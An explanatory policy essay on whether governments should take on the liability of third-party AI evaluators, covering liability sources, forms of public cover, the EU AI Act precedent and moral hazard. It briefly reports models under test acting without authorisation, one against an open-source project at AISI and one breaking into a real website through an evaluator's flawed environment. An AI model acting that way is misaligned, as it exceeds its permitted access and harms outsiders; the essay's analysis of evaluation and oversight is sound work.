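# Should governments take on the liability of private AI evaluators?

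## AI evaluators and the liabilities they carry

Third-party AI evaluators are organisations separate from AI developers that test the developers' systems for danger or audit their safety practices. They include non-profits, private firms and government institutes. When an evaluator's work goes wrong, it can owe money to the developer it worked with or to people it has had no dealings with. In January 2025, a group convened by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research programme at the University of Oxford, suggested that public bodies could take on that liability for a few years so that more evaluators enter the field. The practical effect would depend on which liabilities evaluators can incur and who would otherwise pay for them.

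### What evaluators do, and who pays for it

Developers of advanced AI test their own models before release, and several also bring in outsiders. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for large AI developers, says outside assessments can help confirm a developer's safety claims, bring in independent methods and add expertise. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that outside groups received early versions of the company's GPT-5 model, some with fewer safeguards. METR, a non-profit, measured how long a task the model could complete on its own, and SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, provided a virology test. For another model, gpt-oss, outsiders reviewed OpenAI's own experiments and recommended changes instead of repeating the work, which few organisations beyond the big laboratories could have done.

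AI evaluations vary considerably in how independent they are. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) call an evaluation independent when evaluators can use their own judgement about methods and results, and can publish, without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies computing power and model access. They also require that evaluators be able to repeat their tests and keep working over time. Many evaluators would struggle to meet this standard because the developer usually decides what access they get.

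The field is small. Probably a few hundred people work full time on safety evaluation of the most capable ("frontier") systems, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). METR had between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in models, had 15 to 20. Other private evaluators include Irregular, which tests cybersecurity, and Transluce, which examines the internal workings of models. Government institutes vary in size. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), which began in 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes, includes nine countries and the European Union.

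Private evaluators are funded by philanthropy and payments from developers. METR relies on donations and takes no money from AI companies, though it uses large amounts of free model access from them. METR's funders include AISI, and a small part of METR's income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in cash or in free use of its models, though some decline. It says that no payment depends on the result. Income of these kinds doesn't build up a large reserve. Brundage and colleagues note that auditors typically have far less capital than developers or insurers, and may face liability out of proportion to their fees. An evaluator with a few dozen staff could easily be "judgment-proof", the legal term for a defendant with too few assets to pay the damages it could owe. The threat of a lawsuit deters such a defendant less.

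Testing a model and auditing a company are different jobs, with different risks for the evaluator. A model test establishes what one version of a system can do, or tends to do, under stated conditions. A company audit checks whether the developer's safety claims are true and whether its practices meet a standard, including how it guards its secrets, uses unreleased models internally and decides what to release. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (Ema, Sato and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar distinction between the system and the organisation's internal controls. It warns that the results will fall short of someone's expectations if the parties do not agree beforehand which of the two the auditor is examining. Such a misunderstanding also exposes the auditor to liability, because people sue over disappointed expectations.

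Most evaluation so far has been model testing. At the start of 2026, Brundage and colleagues knew of no explicit outside assessment of a frontier developer's safety culture. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* came closer to a company audit. It assessed the risk that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would act against their developers' intentions. More people are likely to rely on a broad opinion like this than on a test score, and forming it gives the evaluator access to more confidential material. A model test can do direct damage if the model reaches systems outside the test.

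*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries and recommended that public bodies take a direct part in the most safety-critical model tests. Private firms under public oversight could handle much of the rest, including audits of governance and security. Under that plan, the state would already be exposed to liability as a tester in some of the most dangerous work, and public cover would mainly concern the work left to private firms.

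### How an evaluator comes to owe money

The most familiar liability comes from a careless report. Ema and colleagues give the example of an auditor who issues a clean opinion on the AI in a self-driving car, which then causes a crash. To hold the auditor liable, a claimant has to show negligence, meaning that the auditor took less care than a competent professional would have. An error alone is not enough, since even careful work can miss a fault. Possible claimants include the client who paid for the report, a business that relied on it when buying the system, and the people in the car. Who should be able to sue remains open. In *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, asks whether auditors should be liable for faulty audits only to their clients or also to the public.

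A harsh report can also be expensive for the evaluator. Brundage and colleagues describe an auditor who fears that a developer will sue if good-faith findings cause a backlash against the developer's products or a fall in its share price. The auditor might well win, but it would still have to pay its lawyers, and that cost can be a serious loss for a small organisation.

The test itself can also harm outsiders. In July 2026 an AI model under test at AISI acted without authorisation against a real open-source software project. AISI's *Incident Report* states that the investigation has found no resulting real-world harm. AISI is a public body, so any compensation would presumably have come from public money.

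A private evaluator has no such backing by default. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that, in a separate case, a fault in Irregular's testing environment let a model break into a real website. Irregular had found no effect beyond the site's own data, but its review was not yet finished. The owner of such a website could ask the evaluator to pay for repairs and lost business, even if the owner had never read or relied on a report.

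Leaked secrets are a third source of liability. Evaluators hold information that criminals and developers' competitors would like to have. At METR, the most sensitive material includes model architectures, training processes, release dates and internal incidents. METR (2026) restricts information about unreleased models to the researchers who work on them directly, who refer to the models by codename. Such precautions can still fail. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in March 2026 and used up credits worth about $600,000 on publicly available models. The developer had given METR those credits for free, but an evaluator that paid for its own usage might have faced a bill. METR also found that a flaw in one of its public services had made some sensitive model output accessible, although it believes the attackers never reached it. If they had, the developer might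 have claimed for the value of the lost secret, which could far exceed the evaluator's assets.

Finally, an evaluator can be liable for breaking a contract. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the published account. An evaluator that published without such approval could be in breach of contract even if everything it wrote was true. In contract excerpts that OpenAI has released, confidential information includes the outputs of unreleased models, the evaluator's own findings from them, and the terms of the agreement itself. In one excerpt, the duty of confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets, which the evaluator must protect for as long as they remain secret.

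A contract may also contain an indemnity, which is a promise to reimburse someone for damages they have to pay to others. Suppose an evaluator indemnifies a developer against any harm that arises from testing. A model under test damages an outside company's servers, the company sues the developer because the developer has more money, and the developer demands reimbursement from the evaluator. Depending on the wording, the evaluator may have to pay even if it took all reasonable care. It is hard to establish how common these clauses are in AI evaluation. The excerpts from OpenAI cover secrecy and publication and include no indemnity clause, and Brundage and colleagues report that developers and evaluators almost always negotiate their contracts privately, one by one.

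### Why an injured stranger may find it hard to sue

Public debate about liability tends to start with people harmed by an AI system after its release, but they may have a weak case against the evaluator. In common-law countries such as the United Kingdom and the United States, someone who sues for negligence generally has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused their loss.

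Suppose a woman loses her savings to a fraud run with an AI model that an evaluator had judged hard to misuse. The evaluator worked with the developer and never dealt with her, and she has probably never heard of its report. Courts are usually more reluctant to find a duty of care for purely financial loss than for physical injury, and they tend to ask whether the defendant knew who would rely on its statement and for what purpose. A passenger hurt in a car crash would have a stronger case, but would still have to explain why the evaluator, as well as the manufacturer, owed a duty to protect passengers.

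Causation is even harder to prove. Our fraud victim must show that a careful evaluation would have found the weakness, that the developer would then have fixed it or held the model back, and that this would have stopped the fraud. The second step is especially hard to show because the developer, not the evaluator, decides whether to release the model. The first is also difficult. Brundage and colleagues point out that the worst behaviour found in a test is only a lower bound on what the system might do, and that evaluators lack agreed methods that a court could use to judge whether one of them was careless. Developers also change their systems often, so a correct conclusion may become misleading within weeks. NTIA notes that victims may first have trouble proving, or even noticing, that an AI system led to their harm.

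The strongest claims against an evaluator may come from a developer that signed a contract with it, or from an outsider whose computers it damaged during a test. This ranking is based on what each claimant would have to prove, not on decided AI cases. A statute that let the public sue negligent auditors would change the ranking.

### Four forms of public cover, and immunity

Most professions deal with such risks through insurance. The insurer collects premiums from many policyholders and pays the covered losses of the few who suffer them. Professional indemnity insurance pays when a professional's faulty work causes loss. The policyholder normally bears the first part of each loss, called the retention or deductible, partly to limit moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else pays for the losses. Insurance for AI risks is unsettled, and some insurers are moving to exclude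 AI-related harm from their policies.

Public cover is any arrangement in which a public body pays some or all of the damages an evaluator would otherwise owe. It gives the government a contingent liability, a sum it must pay only if some uncertain event happens. The government may pay nothing for years and then a great deal at once. Public cover can take four main forms. To compare them, suppose that a faulty test does $40 million of damage to an outside company, and that the evaluator, which is legally at fault, has $2 million.

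| Arrangement | Whom the victim sues | Who bears the $40 million |
|---|---|---|
| Direct indemnity | The evaluator | The state, apart from any retention |
| State reinsurance, for losses above $10 million | The evaluator | The private insurer bears $10 million and the state $30 million |
| State as defendant | The state | The state |
| State payment above a $10 million cap | The evaluator | The evaluator or its insurer owes $10 million and the state pays $30 million |
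| Immunity | Nobody, or another party such as the developer | The victim, unless another party is liable |

Under a direct indemnity, the evaluator remains the defendant and the state covers its liability. The state has to agree to pay on the evaluator's behalf. If it promises only to reimburse what the evaluator has already paid, an evaluator that has $2 million and owes $40 million cannot make the payment that would trigger reimbursement.

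Reinsurance is insurance for insurers. Under a state reinsurance scheme, the evaluator buys an ordinary policy from a private insurer, and the state covers the part of the loss that the insurer will not. The insurer still has its own money at stake, so it has a reason to inspect the evaluator, set conditions and charge careless clients more. But the scheme requires a private insurer willing to sell the policy.

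When the state replaces the evaluator as defendant, the evaluator avoids both legal costs and damages. The victim gains a defendant that can pay, but must sue under the rules for claims against the state, which may be narrower than those for claims against a private firm.

If the state pays only losses above a cap, the evaluator remains responsible for ordinary losses and the public covers only the very large ones. Losses are divided as in reinsurance, but the state promises to pay the evaluator or the victim directly, without needing an insurer as intermediary. In the example, the evaluator cannot pay its full $10 million share, so the victim would receive $8 million too little unless the law also required the evaluator to carry insurance up to the cap.

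Immunity, unlike all of these, removes the evaluator's debt without giving anyone else the duty to pay, so the victim bears the loss. A safe harbour is a form of immunity that shields conduct from lawsuits or penalties if the evaluator meets stated conditions. Brundage and colleagues favour carefully limited safe harbours for auditors, but warn against a "liability gap" in which neither the developer nor the auditor answers for the harm. A cap on damages is also immunity for the part of the loss above the cap, unless public money covers that part. Cover and immunity can look much the same to the evaluator, and moral hazard arises under either, but for the company with the $40 million loss, the difference is whether it gets paid.

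Under any of the four forms, the government also needs to define which liabilities it covers. It might agree to compensate outsiders harmed by a test but object to paying a developer because an evaluator leaked its trade secrets. If it covered only harm to outsiders, the evaluator would still be liable to the developer for any breach of their contract.

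## The case for temporary public cover

### What the Oxford memo proposed

The suggestion that governments carry evaluators' liability for a few years comes from *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a memo that grew out of a workshop. The memo discusses liability in two short passages and is mostly about whether government institutes, contractors, independent organisations or AI companies should design the tests for a given danger. It also looks at twelve measures that could help a private market for evaluations grow, including public testing tools, research grants, official guidelines and accreditation.

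Thurnherr and colleagues write that evaluators may feel pressure to sign exploitative contracts because they do not know what liability they will have to bear. They recommend clear public guidance to reduce this uncertainty, and add that AI safety institutes could consider "taking on liability for third parties in the short term" to make entering the field less risky. In their memo's conclusion, they group this idea with fast grants as a way for governments to bear part of the cost of entry. They think such help could be useful for the next two to four years but "might not be sustainable or desirable in the long-term". Counted from January 2025, that period ends between January 2027 and January 2029.

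The proposal doesn't specify the form of cover, the kinds of claim, any ceiling on payments or who would qualify. Read strictly, it would cover only organisations that develop evaluations, while many of the liabilities in question fall on those that run them. But the memo treats the distinction between developing and running evaluations as blurry, and its examples of third-party evaluators, Apollo Research and METR, do both.

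The memo lists fifteen authors, with a note that authorship "does not imply agreement with every point". They include staff of Apollo Research and SecureBio, which might benefit from public cover, and staff of the UK institute, which might have to pay for it.

The sentence about taking on liability has a single footnote, "Taylor Wessing, 2017", with no title. Taylor Wessing is a law firm, and the most likely match is its March 2017 article about faulty breast implants, although only the firm, the year and the subject connect it to the memo. Taylor Wessing (2017) explained that PIP, a French manufacturer, hired the German certification company TÜV Rheinland to do the checks required by EU medical-device law. In March 2010, French regulators found that PIP had been using industrial silicone. PIP went into liquidation in 2011, so injured women looked for others to sue. One of them, Elisabeth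 Schmitt, sued TÜV Rheinland in Germany for €40,000, arguing that it would have discovered the fraud if it had looked at PIP's invoices and delivery notes.

The EU's Court of Justice ruled that a certifier has no general duty to make surprise inspections or read a manufacturer's business records, but must act once it has evidence that a device may not comply with the rules. The court accepted that certification exists to protect patients, but left the question of when they can claim damages from a careless certifier to each country's law. In France, a commercial court in Toulon had found against TÜV Rheinland in 2013, an appeal court reversed that decision in 2015, and the Toulon court found against the company again in January 2017. Since a European safety certificate is valid across the EU, a certifier could face similar disputes in several countries and get different results.

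If this is the memo's source, it supports the premise that assessors cannot predict what they might owe, including to people who never dealt with them. It contains no argument that the state should pay instead.

### Why there might be too few evaluators

Two short passages leave most of the reasoning unstated, but the economics of subsidies and insurance can help fill it in. When an evaluator finds that a model could help someone make a weapon, most of the people who benefit are those the weapon might have hurt, and they pay nothing for the test. Stein and colleagues likewise argue that AI developers may impose severe and unpredictable harms on people who never agreed to bear them. Developers will pay only what an evaluation is worth to them, so the market is likely to fund less testing than the public would want.

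Brundage and colleagues argue that private auditors can pay higher salaries and expand more easily than public agencies, which could otherwise do all the testing themselves. They also cite polling in which Americans preferred independent expert evaluation to both company self-assessment and direct government testing.

This reasoning holds only if additional evaluations lead a developer to fix its model or delay the release, or lead a regulator to step in. It also supports subsidies of any kind, and interface, a European think tank, asks the EU and its member states to build up a market of assessors through competitions, grants and other funding. Public cover has an advantage over cash because the potential loss is rare but large. A grant of a few hundred thousand dollars can pay salaries, but it can't cover a $40 million claim. A promise to pay that claim may cost the state nothing in most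 years.

Private insurance could do the same job if insurers could price it. To set a premium, an insurer estimates how often claims will arise and how much each will cost, multiplies the two, and adds its expenses and a margin for error. In AI evaluation, it has little evidence for either estimate. Suppose twenty evaluators work for five years without a claim. At 95% confidence, that record is consistent with each evaluator having anywhere from a zero to about a 3% chance of a claim per year. If a claim would cost $40 million, the expected loss for each evaluator is between zero and $1.2 million a year. A cautious insurer will quote a price near the top of that range or refuse to quote, and an evaluator with a few dozen staff could hardly afford that price.

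Insurers do cover new risks, however. They can use figures from related insurance, such as cyber policies or policies for engineers, and cap payouts. The case for public cover therefore depends on private insurance being unavailable or too limited to be useful, not just expensive for evaluators.

Small organisations may have the most trouble, because some costs of liability hardly shrink with size. A lawyer charges about as much to review a contract for a firm of fifteen people as for one of fifteen thousand. In a 2023 policy paper from a University of Tokyo study group, Ema and colleagues warned that very few people would be willing to audit AI if auditors' legal responsibility were too heavy. They expected that liability could grow out of proportion to audit fees, leaving outside auditors little incentive to take on the work even if demand rose. They suggested considering exemptions from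 liability or an insurance system. An exemption would leave the loss with the victim, and they did not say who would fund the insurance.

Their warning is a forecast based on expert discussions and interviews, and they did not count auditors who had turned work down. Three of the six authors held posts at the audit firm Deloitte Touche Tohmatsu, which would gain from lighter liability. They also gave other reasons for the shortage of AI audits that public cover would not address: few people had the necessary mix of skills, no common standards existed, and companies had little reason to buy an audit because no Japanese law appeared to require one.

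Another problem with the claim that small entrants suffer most is that an evaluator with too few assets to pay a $40 million award has less to fear from one than a university or a large accounting firm does. The claim is more convincing when applied to contracts. A developer may want proof of insurance, or a promise to reimburse its own losses, before it gives an outsider access to an unreleased model. A newcomer that can offer neither will not get the job.

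The developer could remove this obstacle by promising to cover any damages the evaluator owes, but this would make the evaluator more dependent on the developer. Thurnherr and colleagues acknowledge an argument for making AI companies carry most of the cost of evaluation, since they stand to gain most from advanced models. They also warn that evaluators who depend on repeat business from AI companies have an incentive to produce favourable results. Adan and colleagues note that researchers who probe developers' models already risk losing access or facing legal threats. An indemnified evaluator would also know that the developer could drop the promise from the next contract, or contest a claim after a critical report, even if the developer never threatened to do so.

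Public cover would end this dependence, as long as the government did not misuse the same power. A government may want its country's AI companies to succeed, and it may already fund the evaluators it covers, as the UK institute does with METR. Fixing the eligibility rules in advance would reduce the risk of misuse. Thurnherr and colleagues also suggest that public bodies could negotiate with developers on evaluators' behalf, which would let officials see the contracts and spot exploitative terms. This would address developers' leverage over evaluators without committing the state to pay damages.

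The state's main advantage in bearing risk is its size. A $40 million loss would ruin most evaluators, but in a country of 60 million people it comes to less than a dollar each. The state therefore needs less of the margin that a private insurer adds for uncertainty. Spreading losses this way works best when they are limited and unrelated. If many evaluators relied on the same flawed test, or all missed a danger that led to disaster, the claims would arrive together, possibly when public finances were already under strain.

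A public body would also see every claim it paid, and could publish what had gone wrong and how much it had cost. Private insurers could use those figures to set prices, which could allow the public cover to end, but the learning would be slow. Thirty evaluators with four years free of claims would show only that each evaluator's annual chance of a claim was probably below 2.5%, and insurers would still know almost nothing about how large the worst claim could be. Near misses are more common than lawsuits, so a scheme would gather useful evidence much sooner if it required evaluators to report every break-in during a test and every stolen access key, even where nobody sued.

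### The infant-industry argument

The case for temporary public cover resembles the infant-industry argument in trade policy, which economists have long debated. A country's new steelmakers, for example, may be unable to compete with foreign firms that have decades of experience. The government taxes imported steel while the new firms learn, and removes the tax once they can compete.

The usual test for such protection is named after two economists, John Stuart Mill and Charles Bastable. Mill required that the industry eventually survive without help. Bastable added that its later benefits must exceed the total cost of protecting it, with those benefits discounted because they take years to arrive. Many economists also require that other firms benefit from what the pioneer learns. A firm that expects its own later profits to outweigh its early losses can borrow money or find investors, so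 it has less need for public help.

The test was designed for tariffs and needs some adaptation to apply to evaluators' liability, but its condition about learning fits well. Claims against the first evaluators would give insurers the data they need to price policies for later ones, and evaluators who publish their methods help their competitors.

Mill's condition is harder to meet. An evaluator that sells its services could meet it by paying for insurance out of its fees once premiums had fallen. METR could meet it only if its donors were willing to pay the premiums. Unless laws or buyers require evaluations, new evaluators will also compete for the same few contracts, and many will fail when the support ends. Thurnherr and colleagues want a self-sustaining market in the long run, and suggest that public bodies issue guidelines to prepare for mandatory evaluations.

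Bastable's condition requires an estimate of the harm that additional evaluators would prevent, and no reliable figure exists. Thurnherr and colleagues identify one benefit that belongs in the calculation. A country with many independent evaluators could still test models if its government institutes lost their funding. But if the institutes themselves paid the claims, a budget cut would remove the cover along with the public testers, so the cover would be safer as a commitment of the national treasury.

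The test also raises doubts about setting the end date by the calendar alone. Under infant-industry reasoning, support should stop when private insurers offer adequate policies at prices evaluators can afford, which might take one year or ten. If a government promised four years of cover and no insurers were ready by then, it would have to either extend the cover or leave evaluators exposed to liability in the middle of their work.

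### A precedent in the EU's AI Act

EU law already allows a government to take on an assessor's liability in place of an insurer. For some checks, the AI Act relies on notified bodies, usually private organisations that a member state has authorised to check products against EU law. Paragraph 9 of the Act's *Article 31* requires these bodies to take out appropriate liability insurance unless the member state where they are established assumes the liability under national law or is directly responsible for the assessment.

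This clause closely follows Decision 768/2008/EC, a template that the EU adopted in 2008 for its product laws and that already contained both exceptions. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) confirms that the Act builds on this template. At least one other EU product rule has the same exceptions and also requires the insurance to reflect where a certifier works and the possibility that it suspends or withdraws a certificate. Wrongly withdrawing a certificate is the equivalent of an AI evaluator issuing a harsh report that the developer might sue over.

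A duty to insure does not determine who can sue. The medical-device law in Schmitt's case also required certifiers to carry insurance, and the Court of Justice held that this requirement alone did not oblige member states to give patients a right to compensation. The same reasoning would presumably apply to Article 31(9), which helps to ensure that money is available if a notified body is liable but leaves the conditions of liability to other law.

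The clause permits state cover but does not require it, so it is not evidence that any government has provided such cover. It sets no time limit and does not mention new firms or an immature market. It is a precedent for using state cover in place of private insurance, but it does not support the claim that doing so for a few years would bring in more evaluators.

Nor does it reach most of the evaluators that Thurnherr and colleagues had in mind. Under the AI Act, only systems classed as high-risk need a conformity assessment, the formal check that they meet the Act's requirements, and many of those need no outside assessor. Jacobs and colleagues set out the differences:

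| Type of high-risk AI system | Who checks it |
|---|---|
| Biometric systems | A notified body, unless the provider has fully applied official standards or specifications and chooses to check the system itself |
| Systems listed for other uses, such as education and employment | The provider |
| AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever the existing law for that product requires |

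METR is not acting as a notified body when it tests a general-purpose model before release, so Article 31(9) neither requires it to buy insurance nor lets a government assume its liability instead.

In July 2026, the European Union gave more of the work to a public body. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, makes the European Commission responsible for assessing some systems that its AI Office supervises, where the AI Act requires an outside check before sale. An example would be a biometric system that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Because the Commission is responsible for these assessments, no private assessor needs cover for them.

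The reform also delayed the rules for high-risk systems, which will bring customers to the organisations that assess them. Leaseurope, a leasing-industry association, reports that these rules, originally due in August 2026, will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in products. The EU's stated reasons included late technical standards and slow progress by member states in setting up their assessment systems. Organisations seeking authorisation already have to meet the insurance rule, however, because the section of the Act that contains Article 31 has applied since 2 August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*.

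Under the Oxford proposal, two years of cover from January 2025 would end before the high-risk rules created any demand for assessors, and four years would end only a few months after the last of those rules took effect. A government that wanted to help new assessors under the Act would have to start the cover later.

In the meantime, notified bodies authorised under existing product laws may assess the AI in those products if they apply for authorisation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. They must already have passed checks of their independence and competence under those laws. Those checks must have covered certain Article 31 requirements, but not the insurance requirement in paragraph 9. However, many of the product laws follow the same 2008 template and probably have their own insurance clause.

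Established companies are already preparing for the work. DEKRA, a large German testing company, says it is the first organisation accredited for AI biometric systems under the Act. The Dutch Accreditation Council granted the accreditation, and authorisation as a notified body is a separate decision. A company of that size is unlikely to need government cover in place of insurance. A member state could use the exception in Article 31(9) to cover a smaller newcomer to biometric assessment, but it would need a separate law or contract to cover an organisation that tests frontier models.

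## The moral hazard objection

A government that takes over an evaluator's liability removes one of the evaluator's reasons to do careful work. If a careless test leads to a £5 million claim and the state pays it, the evaluator loses little. This objection comes from the economics of accidents and insurance, and from legal writing about auditors, lawyers and others who vouch for their clients. Hardly anyone has raised it against public cover for AI evaluators.

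Besides encouraging care, liability gives any insurer of an evaluator a reason to check the quality of the evaluator's tests and charge more if they are poor. It also makes the people at fault compensate those they hurt, whereas public cover makes taxpayers pay for harm they had no part in causing. These benefits may matter more for some evaluators than for others. NTIA's *Earned Trust through AI System Assurance* (2024) suggests that independent evaluation may depend on exposing auditors to liability while protecting researchers from it.

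### How insurance affects care

Much of the theory comes from Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School. In *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance*, he imagines someone who can spend $1,000 on a precaution that lowers the chance of causing $100,000 of harm from 10% to 7%. The precaution is worth taking because it prevents $3,000 of expected harm, and a person who would have to pay for that harm will take it.

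Now suppose the person buys insurance for the full $100,000. If the insurer can see whether policyholders have taken the precaution, it will charge those who have $3,000 less, and the precaution still pays for itself. If the insurer can't see this, the precaution saves the policyholder nothing, so everyone skips it and the insurer has to charge $10,000. A policy that covers only $60,000 can solve the problem. The policyholder would bear the other $40,000, so the precaution saves him 3% of that, or $1,200, slightly more than it costs. The insurer can therefore expect him to take it, and charges $4,200.

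Insurance therefore doesn't always make people careless, and insurers have a commercial reason to write policies that prevent carelessness. Danzon (1985), in *Liability and liability insurance for medical malpractice*, quotes Shavell's conclusion that "it is not socially beneficial for the government to intervene" in the liability insurance market. But Shavell's basic model assumes that victims always sue, that the person who caused the harm can always pay, and that insurers charge no more than the expected loss. All three assumptions are doubtful for AI evaluators.

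It is also unclear how much of an evaluator's care an insurer could observe. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, contrasts safety devices, which an insurer can check cheaply, with the training of a nuclear plant's operators, which it may be unable to judge. An insurer could check that an evaluator had a written test plan and enough computing power, but would find it much harder to tell whether a researcher had followed up a strange result. A government with its own AI security institute might judge this better than a private insurer, because the institute's staff run similar tests.

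### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator can choose between two tests of a new model. The basic test costs £100,000, and in 10% of evaluations it misses a danger that later causes £5 million of damage. The thorough test costs £250,000 and misses such a danger in 4%. The developer can't tell the tests apart and pays £500,000 for either. For simplicity, the evaluator owes the full £5 million after every miss and chooses whatever earns it the most on average. All the figures are invented.

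If the evaluator has enough money to pay any claim, it will choose the thorough test. The basic test costs £600,000 on average, including £500,000 in expected damages. The thorough test costs £450,000, including £200,000 in expected damages, and leaves a profit of £50,000.

Now suppose the developer will hire only an insured evaluator. The insurer can tell the tests apart but is unsure of the odds, so it charges 1.8 times the expected loss. A firm that runs the thorough test would pay a premium of £360,000, bringing its total cost to £610,000. The fee doesn't cover this, so the firm turns the work down.

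The government then offers full cover for a flat premium of £200,000, the fair price for a firm that tests thoroughly. The firm can now afford to take the job, but the basic test costs it £300,000 including the premium, while the thorough one costs £450,000. It chooses the basic test and makes a profit of £200,000. The state collects £200,000 and pays out £500,000 on average, so it loses £300,000 per evaluation.

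| Who bears the loss from a miss | Total cost of basic test | Total cost of thorough test | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm, which can pay in full | £600,000 | £450,000 | Runs the thorough test |
| A private insurer charging 1.8 times the expected loss | £1,000,000 | £610,000 | Turns the work down |
| The state, for a flat £200,000 | £300,000 | £450,000 | Runs the basic test |
| The firm, up to its £1 million in assets, and then the victims | £200,000 | £290,000 | Runs the basic test |

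The flat premium causes this problem. If the state could tell the tests apart, it could charge £500,000 to cover the basic test and £200,000 to cover the thorough one, and the firm would go back to testing thoroughly. The government could also help the firm buy the private policy. A subsidy of slightly more than £110,000 would make the thorough test profitable and cost the state little more than a third of what it loses under flat public cover. This is a strong argument against public cover where an insurer can judge the work and is willing to sell a policy, but it doesn't apply where no insurer will quote a price.

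The state's £300,000 loss also leaves out what happens if the firm doesn't evaluate the model, in which case the developer might release it untested. Suppose an untested model has a 20% chance of causing the same £5 million of damage, an expected harm of £1 million. The basic test costs £100,000 and cuts that chance to 10%, which halves the expected harm, so society is £400,000 better off with a careless evaluator than with none. If the chance of damage after testing stays at 10%, the basic test is worth its cost as long as the untested model's chance is above 12%.

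Shavell's models leave little room for this possibility because in them the activity itself creates the danger, as running a nuclear plant does. Evaluation is different because an AI model can do harm even if nobody tests it. Poor testing makes things worse if the developer would otherwise have held the model back, or if a careless report replaces a careful one. A government would therefore need to know whether public cover was adding evaluations or replacing good ones.

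### Evaluators with little to lose

The last row of the table shows an uninsured firm with £1 million in assets. It can't lose more than it has, so it treats a £5 million claim like a £1 million claim. The thorough test costs £150,000 more than the basic one and lowers the chance of a miss by six percentage points. That reduction is worth only £60,000 to this firm, so it runs the basic test even without public cover. Thorough testing pays only for a firm that stands to lose at least £2.5 million from a miss, because 6% of £2.5 million is £150,000.

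This is the judgment-proof problem, which Shavell analysed in 1986. He showed that people with fewer assets take less care and that those with very few may take none. They also have less reason to buy insurance. If our firm bought £5 million of cover, four-fifths of the premium would pay for losses that the firm could not have paid itself and that victims would otherwise have borne.

Public cover can't make this firm any less careful about its choice of test, since it would choose the basic test even without cover. But victims would receive £5 million after a miss instead of £1 million. The firm would have no financial reason to join the scheme, because the £200,000 premium is twice the £100,000 it expects to pay in damages without cover, so the government or the firm's clients would have to require it to join.

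The moral hazard objection is therefore weakest for the small evaluators that public cover is meant to help, and strongest for large testing companies and accounting firms. A company with £50 million to lose has a strong incentive to test thoroughly until the state takes over its liability. It is also better able to buy private insurance or pay claims itself. Limiting cover to small entrants would avoid much of the damage to incentives, although some firms might then set up subsidiaries with little capital to qualify.

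In the example, the evaluator is liable for every miss. In practice, a claimant would usually have to prove negligence, and Shavell found that the judgment-proof problem is less severe under a negligence rule. If courts treat the thorough test as reasonable care, a firm that runs it owes nothing even when it misses a danger. Choosing the thorough test then removes a 10% chance of liability, which makes it worthwhile for any firm with at least £1.5 million at stake.

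That benefit depends on courts being able to recognise reasonable care. As Brundage and colleagues observed, evaluators have no agreed methods that a court could use for this. Shavell notes that uncertainty about the legal standard tends to make people take too much care, as when doctors order unnecessary tests to protect themselves from lawsuits. An evaluator might similarly write a report with so many qualifications that nobody can act on it. Insurance should reduce this overcaution, so weakening the threat of liability somewhat could improve an evaluator's work.

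Even a rich evaluator may have too little reason to be careful if most of its mistakes never lead to a successful claim. In the example, thorough testing saves such a firm money only if it expects to pay for at least half of its misses. It could end up paying for a much smaller share of the misses that harm strangers, who would find it hard to win a claim. Liability may therefore protect developers, who can sue under their contracts, more than it protects the public.

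A government might try to restore the incentive by making the firm bear the first £1 million of each loss. In our example this retention isn't enough, because the firm has the same £1 million at stake as before. To restore the incentive, a miss would also have to cost the firm £1.5 million in future business. With the £200,000 premium and the retention, the basic test earns the firm £100,000 per evaluation on average, so the firm would have to lose fifteen contracts. That could happen to an evaluator whose few clients all talked to one another. But a client that mainly wants a favourable report may not leave a careless evaluator.

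These calculations also assume that evaluators care only about money. The staff of a donor-funded evaluator such as METR presumably want to find dangerous models even if nobody can sue them for missing one, and its donors might stop funding it after a serious error. The assumption fits commercial firms better, and they are also more likely to expand in response to a subsidy.

A government could exclude poor firms instead of covering them. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, studied rules that allow people to do a risky activity only if they have enough money or insurance. He found that the best asset requirement is lower than the full harm they might cause, because a higher one shuts out too many people whose activity is worthwhile. In our example, a £2.5 million minimum would be enough to make every evaluator test thoroughly, but it would exclude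 the firm with £1 million. Compulsory insurance could let that firm in, and it works better than an asset requirement if insurers can observe how careful a firm is. If they can't, it may work worse, because insurance weakens the incentive to be careful.

### Whether evaluators can act as gatekeepers

Legal scholars have a separate reason for holding third parties liable. *Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986) used the term "gatekeeper liability" for liability imposed on private parties who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with it. For example, an auditor that won't sign a company's accounts can make it difficult for the company to sell shares. If the auditor is liable for a client's fraud, it has a reason to look for fraud and to refuse to sign if it finds any.

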